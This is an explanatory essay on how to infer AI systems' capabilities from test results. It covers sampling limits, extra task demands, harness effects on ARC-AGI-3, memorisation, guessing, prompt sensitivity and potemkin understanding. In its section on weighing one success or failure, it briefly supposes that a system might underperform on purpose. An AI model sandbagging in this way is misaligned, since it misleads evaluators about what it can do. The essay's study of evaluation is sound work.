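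They show that a tester can estimate average performance on several known distributions by drawing items from one well-chosen mix and reweighting the results for each distribution. The number of items needed depends on how well the mix covers those distributions. For example, estimating System A's success rate on double negations alone would take about five times as many items from the 90/10 mix as from the half-and-half mix, because double negations are five times rarer in it. If the distributions have no items in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately.

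This method needs no assumptions about how the system works, because the tester samples from every kind of item that matters. The negative result is about claims that cover every instance of a task that has an enormous number of them, such as addition.

Suppose a tester wants to estimate, to within 1,000, how many mistakes a system would make across all sums of two whole numbers below 1,048,576. There are about 1.1 trillion such sums. One system might get every sum right, while another might get only 2,001 wrong, all consecutive in a numbered list of the sums but starting anywhere in it.

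With 137 million tests, the tester has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If the tester misses it, both systems answer every test correctly. An estimate of 1,000 mistakes or fewer is then too low for the flawed system by more than 1,000, and any higher estimate is too high for the perfect system by more than 1,000. So if a coin toss determines which system the tester gets, the estimate will be off by more than 1,000 at least three times in eight. Choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because correct answers look the same for both systems.

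In general, if $2^n$ is the number of instances, $T$ the number of tests and $M$ the acceptable error in the count, the tester can't guarantee success even two times in three when

$$T(2M + 1) \leq \frac{2^n}{4}$$

The proof assumes that the tester sees only whether answers are right and can't inspect the system's workings. It also assumes that the guarantee must hold for every system of a certain type, and that this type includes some systems with a hidden block of errors. Wu and colleagues use circuits made of simple logical operations, and show that a small circuit is enough to produce such a block. They expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them.

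The proof also concerns the number of errors rather than their share. The 2,001 mistakes in the example amount to about two in a billion. If the 137 million tests were a random sample and the answers were all correct, the tester could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about one in 46 million. That is excellent average performance, but some 24,000 sums could still be wrong. If 1% of all sums were wrong, 500 random tests would almost certainly include at least one error. The result therefore matters most when rare errors are very harmful, or when users are likely to ask exactly the questions on which the system fails.

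A tester who knows more about the system can do much better. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system that, if flawed, must follow one of certain simple rules (parity functions), each of which is wrong on exactly half of all instances. Ten random tests would miss such a flaw only about once in 1,000 times. So few tests can be this reliable because the tester has already ruled out systems with a small hidden block of errors.

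Any inference from tested items to untested ones needs an assumption about how the two are related. If two systems give the same answers on a test but differ elsewhere, any method that uses only those answers must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. The ADeLe program depends on a model doing about equally well on items with the same ratings, and METR's curve depends on success falling steadily as tasks get longer. Even a random sample supports conclusions about future items only if those items come from the same pool.

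Testers can check these assumptions by running more tests, as METR did when it found that video length hardly mattered. But those tests are also limited, and applying their results to untested items requires another assumption.

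## Why can a system fail despite a capability, or succeed without it?

To infer anything about untested items, a tester needs to know why the system passed or failed the tested ones. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of nerves, and another who passes by cheating. Psychologists who study people check for both, but Millière and Rathkopf think researchers who study language models check almost only for the second.

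### Demands unrelated to the capability

Many tests make *extra demands*, which have nothing to do with the capability the tester wants to measure. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic harder, but putting the same numbers into a story adds an extra demand, because the system also has to understand the story. Young children often have the ability a task is meant to test but fail because they misunderstand the question or can't remember all the information.

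Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suspected that extra demands would hurt weaker models most. They gave 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters the same items in two formats. In the more demanding grammar test, a model was given "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was more correct. In the less demanding test, they asked no question and only checked whether the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For reasoning problems, they either had the model write its own answer or checked which of a few given answers it assigned the highest probability.

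The models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. In that format, OLMo 7B also showed its abilities earlier in training. A developer who used only the more demanding format could therefore conclude that a small model lacks an ability it has. Hu and Frank don't know whether the pattern continues in much larger models.

The effect of model size was statistically clear in three of the four areas tested. The exception was a set of trick questions, such as one about a chair and a coat that cost $13 together, where the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the less demanding format, a model passed if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. Larger models gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the right one. Small models gave the right answer a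 slightly higher probability, but they gave odd answers a higher probability than either. A small model could pass without being able to solve the problem, so removing extra demands can also remove part of what the test should measure.

Extra demands distort comparisons between models and people when only one side gets help with them. In "The dogs that the boy likes are hungry", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", not with the closer noun "boy". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled harder sentences of this kind, with clauses nested inside other clauses, better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people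 had faced.

A tester can check whether an extra demand caused a failure by giving the system the same items in another format, or by adding *control items* that contain only the extra demand. If a model can't reliably answer 1 or 2 when asked which of two sentences is longer, its failures on the grammar test are weak evidence about its grammar.

### Many easy steps in one item

An item with many easy steps is hard to get entirely right, which is why the ADeLe method rates items for volume. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a ten-step item is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Combining many steps in one item can also make a small improvement look large. If the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the score on ten-step items goes from 60% to 90%, and the score on 50-step items from 8% to 61%.

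A tester can test for this effect by giving the system the steps one at a time. If it gets 95% of them right and scores about 60% on the ten-step items, errors on single steps explain the whole shortfall. If it scores only 40% on those items, combining the steps must add a difficulty, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A score above 60% suggests that the system notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

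### Limits on output and computation

A long solution can also exceed the space or computation a system is allowed to use. Researchers argued about this in 2025 after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles got large enough. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

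Lawsen replied that the models had run out of room to write down all the moves. In preliminary tests, models did well when he asked instead for a program that generates the moves. But the Apple researchers had also reported that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had room for more.

Both sides could be partly right. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If a model needs ten tokens to write a move and can write 64,000 in total, it can't finish a list for more than twelve disks, however well it understands the puzzle. It has enough room for ten disks, but if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the list without a mistake only 36% of the time.

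Asking for a program avoids both problems, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may reproduce a program from its training data. A better control would be to show the model positions from the middle of a solution and ask for the next move. This takes little space, and those positions are less likely to be in the training data.

Limits on computation can matter even when the answer is a single word. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state any number of times before it answers. In one question, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

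A tester can run the same items with several limits. If the success rate rises with the limit, a failure at a low limit doesn't prove that the system lacks the capability. If the system fails well before reaching the limit, the limit probably isn't the cause.

### Two set-ups for the same games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much a model's *harness* can matter. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The benchmark's score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

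OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, since the model had beaten much more complicated video games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers found when they read the model's attempts. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

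OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much. This is an example of *elicitation*, prompted by a result that didn't fit the others. However, OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It also reported the gain only for both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

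In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these scores for different settings of reasoning effort, on games outside the public set:

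| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at maximum effort. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. Runs with the adapter were also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort.

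Comparing models across the two columns is misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error, including in TNW's own coverage.

A harness can also supply the skill itself. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Testing a harness on new games is therefore a good way to tell whether it removes an obstacle or contains part of the solution.

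François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. By this rule, the higher score is fair evidence of what Astra can work out about an unfamiliar game, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games.

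But ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. If the capability being tested includes deciding what to write down and remember, then having to take good notes isn't an extra demand, and 62.7% is the more relevant score. The tester has to say which capability the test is for before anyone can decide which harness measures it better.

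### Memorised answers and giveaway cues

A model can also score well on a test without having the capability it is meant to measure. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists several ways this can happen. The model may have seen the test questions in training. It may have seen similar questions and pieced together an answer from those, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls *approximate retrieval*. Or it may be using cues in the questions that the test designers never noticed.

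New items are the usual check for memorisation, but they may also be harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 75% on a new one. If the tests are equally hard and the model always gets memorised items right, it must have memorised 60% of the old test, because 60% plus three quarters of the remaining 40% is 90%. But suppose an older model, trained before either test existed, scores ten points lower on the new test than on the old one. If the new items are ten points harder for the first model too, it would have scored about 85% on the old test without memorising anything, and would have to memorise only a third of the items to reach 90%.

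Another option is to alter old items. Yoon and colleagues inserted negations into benchmark questions, and the models often repeated their answers, perhaps partly because they had memorised them.

Lewis and Mitchell altered puzzles that had led other researchers to credit GPT-3 with reasoning by analogy. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way. Their versions used alphabets with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

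Webb and colleagues, who had published the original results, argued that the new puzzles also require counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running programs. Millière and Rathkopf think this extra demand could explain the gap, because people can look back at the alphabet and count easily. The models' poor results may therefore not mean that they had only learned to handle familiar strings and couldn't reason by analogy. A change that makes no difference to people can still add a demand for a model. Control items could test this explanation by requiring only the counting, such as asking which letter comes two places after *k* in the new alphabet.

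A famous case of a hidden cue is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1904, a German commission concluded that he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

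Pfungst removed the possible cue and kept everything else the same. For a multiple-choice test, a tester can delete the questions and leave only the options. If a system still picks the right one of four options much more than 25% of the time, either the options contain clues to the answer or the system has memorised them. Testing it on new questions with options written in the same style would help show which.

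Finding the right control can take years. In a 2007 study, infants who watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down mostly reached for the helper. Another group later noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The original study's first author disputed these controls, but a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell believes AI researchers need more exchanges like this.

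### Guessing among options

Guessing needs no hidden cue. If a system knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 70% means that it can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. The share may be even lower if the model can rule out some options, because a guess between two remaining options is right half the time.

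An *open-ended* version, without options, removes nearly all the benefit of guessing. But Hu and Frank found that writing an answer makes extra demands, so a lower score on this version can reflect those demands as well as the loss of the options. If the system in the example scores 50% without options, random guessing accounts for ten of the 20 points it lost. The other ten may come from ruling out options or from trouble writing the answer in an acceptable form. Reading the answers marked wrong should help distinguish these causes, since a right answer in the wrong format looks quite different from an incorrect one.

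### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also answer new, open-ended items correctly by a method that won't work on others. Mitchell's group tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as horizontal and vertical. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the new grid.

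When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. If a model and a person each got 80 out of 100 grids right, the model would have stated the intended rule for about 56 of them and the person for about 72.

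A stated rule isn't always the rule a system used, but Mitchell argues that the models' rules are informative because they almost always matched the grids that the models produced, including the wrong ones. In one puzzle, o3's rule misdescribed the examples but happened to produce the correct grid. Google's Gemini based its rule for the same puzzle on the numbers that stood for the colours, which should have been irrelevant. That rule fitted all the examples but led to a wrong answer.

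The same study also found that models sometimes failed despite having the relevant ability. When they received pictures instead of numbers, they did badly, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy overestimated the models' reasoning with numbers and underestimated it with pictures.

Millière and Rathkopf object to counting a method as wrong just because people don't use it, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. They argue that a model that adds by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, while one that looks up sums in a huge table can't, because it has no answer for sums outside the table. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, which are the best understood, but they don't think an ability must work as it does in people.

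*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers may expect near-perfect scores from models while excusing people's mistakes as lapses of performance.

Mitchell's findings still matter. Gemini's rule is suspect because it depends on an arbitrary numbering of the colours, and it would also be suspect if a person used it. A tester could renumber the colours and rerun the same puzzles. A model with a strange but general method should do as well as before, while one that relies on the old numbers should do worse.

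### How much one success or failure counts

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a system has a capability. One result can still be stronger evidence than the other, depending on how often a system with the capability would pass and how often a system without it would.

Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a system has some capability, and then gives it one item. The next table uses invented rates to show what the tester should believe afterwards:

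| Test | Success rate with the capability | Success rate without it | Chance of capability after a success | Chance of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New open-ended item | 70% | 1% | 99% | 23% |
| Four-option item | 70% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| New open-ended item, better elicitation | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harness that contains part of the solution | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

In the first row, a success makes it almost certain that the system has the capability, but a failure still leaves almost one chance in four that it does. A system is very unlikely to guess the right answer to a new, open-ended question, while many things can make a capable system fail. One clear success is therefore usually stronger evidence than one clear failure. This advantage nearly disappears when the question has four options, because the system could have guessed correctly.

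Better elicitation mainly makes failures more informative, because a capable system has fewer ways to fail once the tester has removed the obvious obstacles. But if the harness supplies part of the solution, a success is much weaker evidence of the capability. A system might also underperform on purpose, and its failures would then be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than any of these figures suggest.

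All of this is about whether a system *can* do something. One success is only weak evidence that it does so reliably, and one failure disproves the claim that it never fails.

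## What if AI systems do not have stable capabilities?

One success or failure can be evidence of a capability only if the system has something that can properly be called a capability. There are serious arguments that AI systems often have nothing of the kind.

It makes sense to speak of people's capabilities because their successes follow a fairly orderly pattern. Someone who can add 50-digit numbers can almost certainly add four-digit ones, so a tester who has seen them do the hard sums can skip the easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that could add 50-digit numbers but might fail when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed with "3913 + 92 =".

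If a system's success doesn't fall as demand rises, there is no level of demand at which it starts to fail, so it has no capability level to measure. A tester could still fit a curve to the results and read off a number, but the number wouldn't help predict which new items the system will get right. We would have only a list of results, and the term "capability", which comes from the study of people, would not describe anything in the system.

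### Failures on easy items

Zhou and his colleagues tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They scored each item's difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail it. Even on the easiest items, no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right after correction for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty.

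But success also fell noticeably for all the models as difficulty rose. These two findings are compatible. If a system's success rate falls steadily from 85% on the easiest items to 20% on the hardest, it isn't safe to rely on at any difficulty, but a tester can still describe its results with an ability level and a noise level, as measurement layouts do. Failures on easy items refute only the claim that a system never fails on them, which is much stronger than the claim that it has a capability.

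Later models also made simple mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes benchmarks of simple tasks from which researchers had removed errors and ambiguities. Almost every leading model of the time still made at least one mistake on almost every benchmark. But removing these flaws changed the error counts considerably, so faulty questions had caused some of the apparent failures.

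In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported a much larger gap between people and models on 85 visual problems. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. However, GPT-5.5 failed consistently, scoring zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, as we would expect from a system that lacks an ability most people take for granted.

### Whose difficulty?

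Results may also look disorderly because we have ranked the items' difficulty wrongly. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time. The difficulty of the puzzles was more similar between models than between any model and people.

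*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of many studies in which language models graded short written answers, also found that the questions human graders disagreed on weren't reliably the ones models graded badly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models converge on shared estimates of question difficulty, which differ systematically from students' actual experience. This is a reason for caution about methods that use a language model to rate demands, although GPT-4o's ratings for the ADeLe method were close to the human consensus.

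A better check of the order of difficulty uses demands that can be counted. In *RELIC* (2025), a model receives the rules of an artificial language and has to decide whether a string of words obeys them. Accuracy fell to near chance as the number of rules and the length of the string increased, and the same examples were hard for most models. The exceptions were two small versions of GPT-4.1, which tended to label strings as obeying the rules whether or not they did.

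Model scores seem less consistent in software engineering. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven models on about 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude scoring higher on eight and Astra on six.

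Luck probably explains some of these differences. If a model's score on the same task typically varied by 30 points between attempts, two equally good models would differ by 40 points or more on three or four tasks in 100, even after averaging five attempts. Fourteen is well above that, so a single scale of difficulty is unlikely to fit both models, and a tester would need at least two capabilities to explain their results.

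The order of difficulty can change even within one set of questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares MMLU questions in English with the same questions in six other languages. After a correction for overall differences between the languages, 21% of the questions had a significantly different difficulty in Spanish, and 69% did in Swahili. Poor translations could explain some of these differences.

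*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tests for order directly, using medical questions. Its *person-fit* statistic compares a model's right and wrong answers with the pattern that item response theory predicts for a model of that ability. A model that misses easy questions and gets hard ones right receives a strongly negative value. Models with high ability in a topic mostly had normal values, but those with low ability often didn't. Many of the odd patterns came from weak models that correctly answered at least three questions most models missed, each answered correctly by fewer than one model in five. The researchers attribute the odd patterns to sensitivity to question format, though lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would produce much the same patterns.

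### How much the wording matters

A person who can answer a question can usually answer it in another format too. Language models are less dependable in this respect, and some of the published differences are enormous:

- *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work, cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in such things as spacing and capital letters.
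- The same review cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best.
- *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

These are extremes, and the first two come from older models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring methods cause much of the problem. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates. Some common scoring methods accept only an exact string, or use only the probabilities of certain fixed answers, so a model that answers correctly with a synonym gets no credit. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are steadier than most researchers believed.

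Jo and Wilson found moderate differences when they compared models' scores on each benchmark's original wording with their average scores over many rewordings. For seven small open models, the gap was as large as 15 points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, it was at most about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on hard science questions.

Irrelevant information can lower scores more than rewording does. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points. The drop was 21 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring. It was largest on problems that the models rated as easy. Some of this difference between easy and hard problems is unavoidable, because a red herring can't lower the score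 on a problem that a model never solves.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares a model's ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that gives credit only if the model succeeds on all ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 dropped from 96% to 88% and the open model Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%.

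If these failures had occurred at random, the drops would have been larger. A model that succeeds on each version 96% of the time would succeed on all ten 66% of the time, and one that succeeds on each version 83% of the time would succeed on all ten 16% of the time. The failures must therefore have clustered on certain instructions, which suggests that something in those instructions caused them.

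### Shifts that do not average out

Failures with a cause are a problem for the usual statistical models. Classical test theory and item response theory both treat whatever they leave unexplained as noise that averages to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, and propose a more realistic equation for the result on question $i$:

$$\text{result}_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i$$

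Here $\theta_i$ is the system's underlying ability on the question, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording $x_i$, the sampling settings $h$ and the surrounding context $c$.

Suppose a model would get 80% of some questions right, averaged over all the ways people might ask them. A benchmark asks each question once, always in the same style, and this style lowers the model's accuracy by 12 points, so its expected score is 68%. With 10,000 questions, the random error is less than one point, but the score is still about 12 points too low. A weaker model that averages 68% and isn't affected by the style would get about the same score. The tester couldn't use the results to tell the two models apart, even after adding more questions in the same style.

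Asking each question in several ways helps measure an ability. In Jo and Wilson's data, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones on the original questions about causes, but the larger ones did better when scores were averaged over 20 wordings. The average still includes any shift in score that the chosen wordings share. It equals the ability only if those wordings are a fair sample of natural ones, and nobody knows how often people use each wording.

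Jo and Wilson therefore have to assume that the shifts average to zero over natural wordings. This in effect defines ability as an average over those wordings. A version of the original problem then returns, because ability depends on how people phrase the questions, even though it may not depend on which questions are in the test. If schoolchildren and lawyers phrase the same questions differently, a model can have a different ability for each group. To avoid this, a tester could treat awkward wording as a demand and measure it like any other.

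### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a *keystone* if only people who understand a concept can answer them correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages of Russian legend.

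"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the keystones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

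The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them separately whether their output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, so language models are not inherently this inconsistent.

One explanation is that defining a concept and applying it are separate abilities in these models, although they usually go together in people. The models could then have a stable level of each, and the mistake would be using definitions to test for both. A tester could respond by adding questions to the keystone that require applying the concept. When Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this, models that passed the longer keystone were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. That is a strict standard, however, since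 a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

The comparison with people also needs more evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues judge from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Their judgement is plausible for recognising a rhyme, but less obvious for inventing a game in which only certain players have a move that is best whatever the others do.

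### Are capabilities real, or convenient summaries?

Even if results are orderly, it may be a mistake to think of a capability as a thing inside the system. Philosophers use the term *reification* for treating an abstraction as a concrete object. Burden accepts that capability-oriented evaluation reifies capabilities, but he doesn't think reification is always a fallacy. For example, physicists find it useful to identify a location in an object as its centre of mass, although the reification of nature in "Mother Nature abhors a vacuum" is much harder to defend.

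Burden uses construct validity to separate useful constructs from the rest. A construct must predict later results (*predictive validity*), and conclusions drawn from it must hold outside the original study (*external validity*). A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. A test that is excellent for people may therefore be useless for dogs. Human exams might also be unsuitable for language models, even if a model can read the questions.

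In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Baidu researchers Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) define a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across structured conditions, without referring to anything hidden. They group test items that provide similar information, set the same type of task, and require the same operations and form of answer. Because they think a single failure proves little, they diagnose a weakness only when a model fails repeatedly on similar items.

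This definition is easier to apply than one based on hidden properties, but it is less useful for prediction. A success rate on a group of similar items is still performance on a narrow distribution, and the definition gives no reason to expect any particular success rate on an untested group.

A pattern alone does not seem to explain one of the researchers' own cases. After further training, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell by almost half, to 25.1. Li and colleagues found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, so the scoring program did not count the answer as correct. The training procedure had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When they restored this signal and trained on the same data, the score was 66.4, higher than before the further training.

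The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning had not weakened, even while its score was low, and the correct answers in its overlong responses are good evidence for this. Their conclusion is about a property of the model that its scores did not show, so it goes beyond describing one pattern of results replacing another.

### What a defender of capabilities can reply

When a system's results don't match its estimated capabilities, the tester may have missed something the task demands. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that "jagged", a common word for such uneven results, is only a description unless we know which intermediate steps a task requires. The paper studies a task with known steps, in which a small network adds up some figures, then combines one of the sums with information from earlier rounds to predict what comes next. The network computed the sums unevenly,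 which explained some but not all of its bad predictions.

A defender can also report a system's inconsistency as part of its profile. In the grammar tests of *M-GATE* (2026), a model's best and worst accuracy across three runs differed by a median of 22 points, about twice what sampling noise would produce. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment. Several did the job perfectly on some runs and failed completely on others, so a buyer would care more about their consistency than their average accuracy.

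Repeating the same prompt shows how much a system varies by chance, while rewording the prompt shows how much it depends on the wording. A profile should report these separately, because more attempts will average out the chance variation but not the effect of a bad prompt. A profile can also contain too much noise to be useful. In a measurement layout with a noise level of 0.9, for example, abilities and demands determine only 10% of the prediction, so there is little point in reporting the abilities.

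Another reply is to define the capability more narrowly. If the order of difficulty changes between languages, a tester can limit the claim to knowledge of biology *as tested in English*. Each restriction makes the claim more likely to be true but less useful. System A may have a stable ability to handle simple negation in short English sentences with one prompt, but a customer with longer sentences or a different prompt would learn little from knowing this.

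The last reply is to use the word "capability" only where it helps with prediction. We could then speak of a model's level on the artificial languages in *RELIC*, where success depends on the number of rules and the length of the string. A time horizon would be the wrong measure for questions about videos, where METR found that length hardly mattered. On this view, some AI systems will have stable capabilities for some kinds of task, and evaluators will have to find out which systems and which tasks.

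### When no result could refute the claim

The reply that a demand is missing is often right, but a tester can use it to explain away any failure. Imagine a test of ten items in which luck plays no part, so that a system passes every item up to its level and fails every item above it. There are 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures. How many of them are compatible with the tester's theory depends on how many separate demands it contains:

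| Separate demands | Items for each demand | Patterns the theory permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 243 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

Nearly every pattern of results would refute a theory that has one demand and an order of difficulty fixed in advance, but no pattern would refute a theory that has a separate demand for each item. In the second case, the system's ability profile would just repeat its results, and nobody could use it to predict the result on an eleventh item. Luck makes real cases less clear-cut, but adding demands still makes any set of results easier to fit.

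Testers can reasonably look for a missing demand after a failure, but they go wrong if they use the same failures both to think of the demand and to confirm it. System A gets 99% of simple negations right in short sentences and 93% in long ones, so a tester would predict a score of 94.2% on a new test in which 80% of the sentences are long. Suppose the new test consists of 1,000 sentences from contracts and A gets only 85%, which is far outside the margin of error of about 1.5 points.

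The tester now suggests that legal vocabulary is an additional demand. If that is right, A should score about 94% on the same sentences rewritten in everyday words, with their length and negations unchanged. If A still scores 85%, the explanation is wrong, and the tester should admit that the claim of a stable capability has failed this test instead of proposing another demand.

Li and colleagues' explanation of the BIG-Bench Hard result passed a check of this kind. If the missing stop signal caused the drop, restoring it should raise the score without any change to the data, and it did.

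Burden's demand for predictive validity points in the same direction, but a tester would have to make some commitments before seeing the new results:

- The tester lists the demands and has people rate the new items without knowing which ones the system got right.
- The tester decides which changes of wording and settings shouldn't matter, and how large a shift would be too large.
- The tester publishes a predicted success rate for each kind of item, with a margin of error, and says which results would lead to dropping the claim.
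- The tester names a simpler method that the predictions have to beat, such as using the system's average score or its old success rates for each kind of item.

Mitchell observes that most studies of AI systems report accuracy on one benchmark and don't test whether the results survive repeated prompts, harmless changes to the questions, or a different benchmark for the same ability. A tester who makes these commitments needs to run all three checks. The new test must also have a different mix of items from the old one, because otherwise the old average will predict the new score well whether or not the system has a stable capability.
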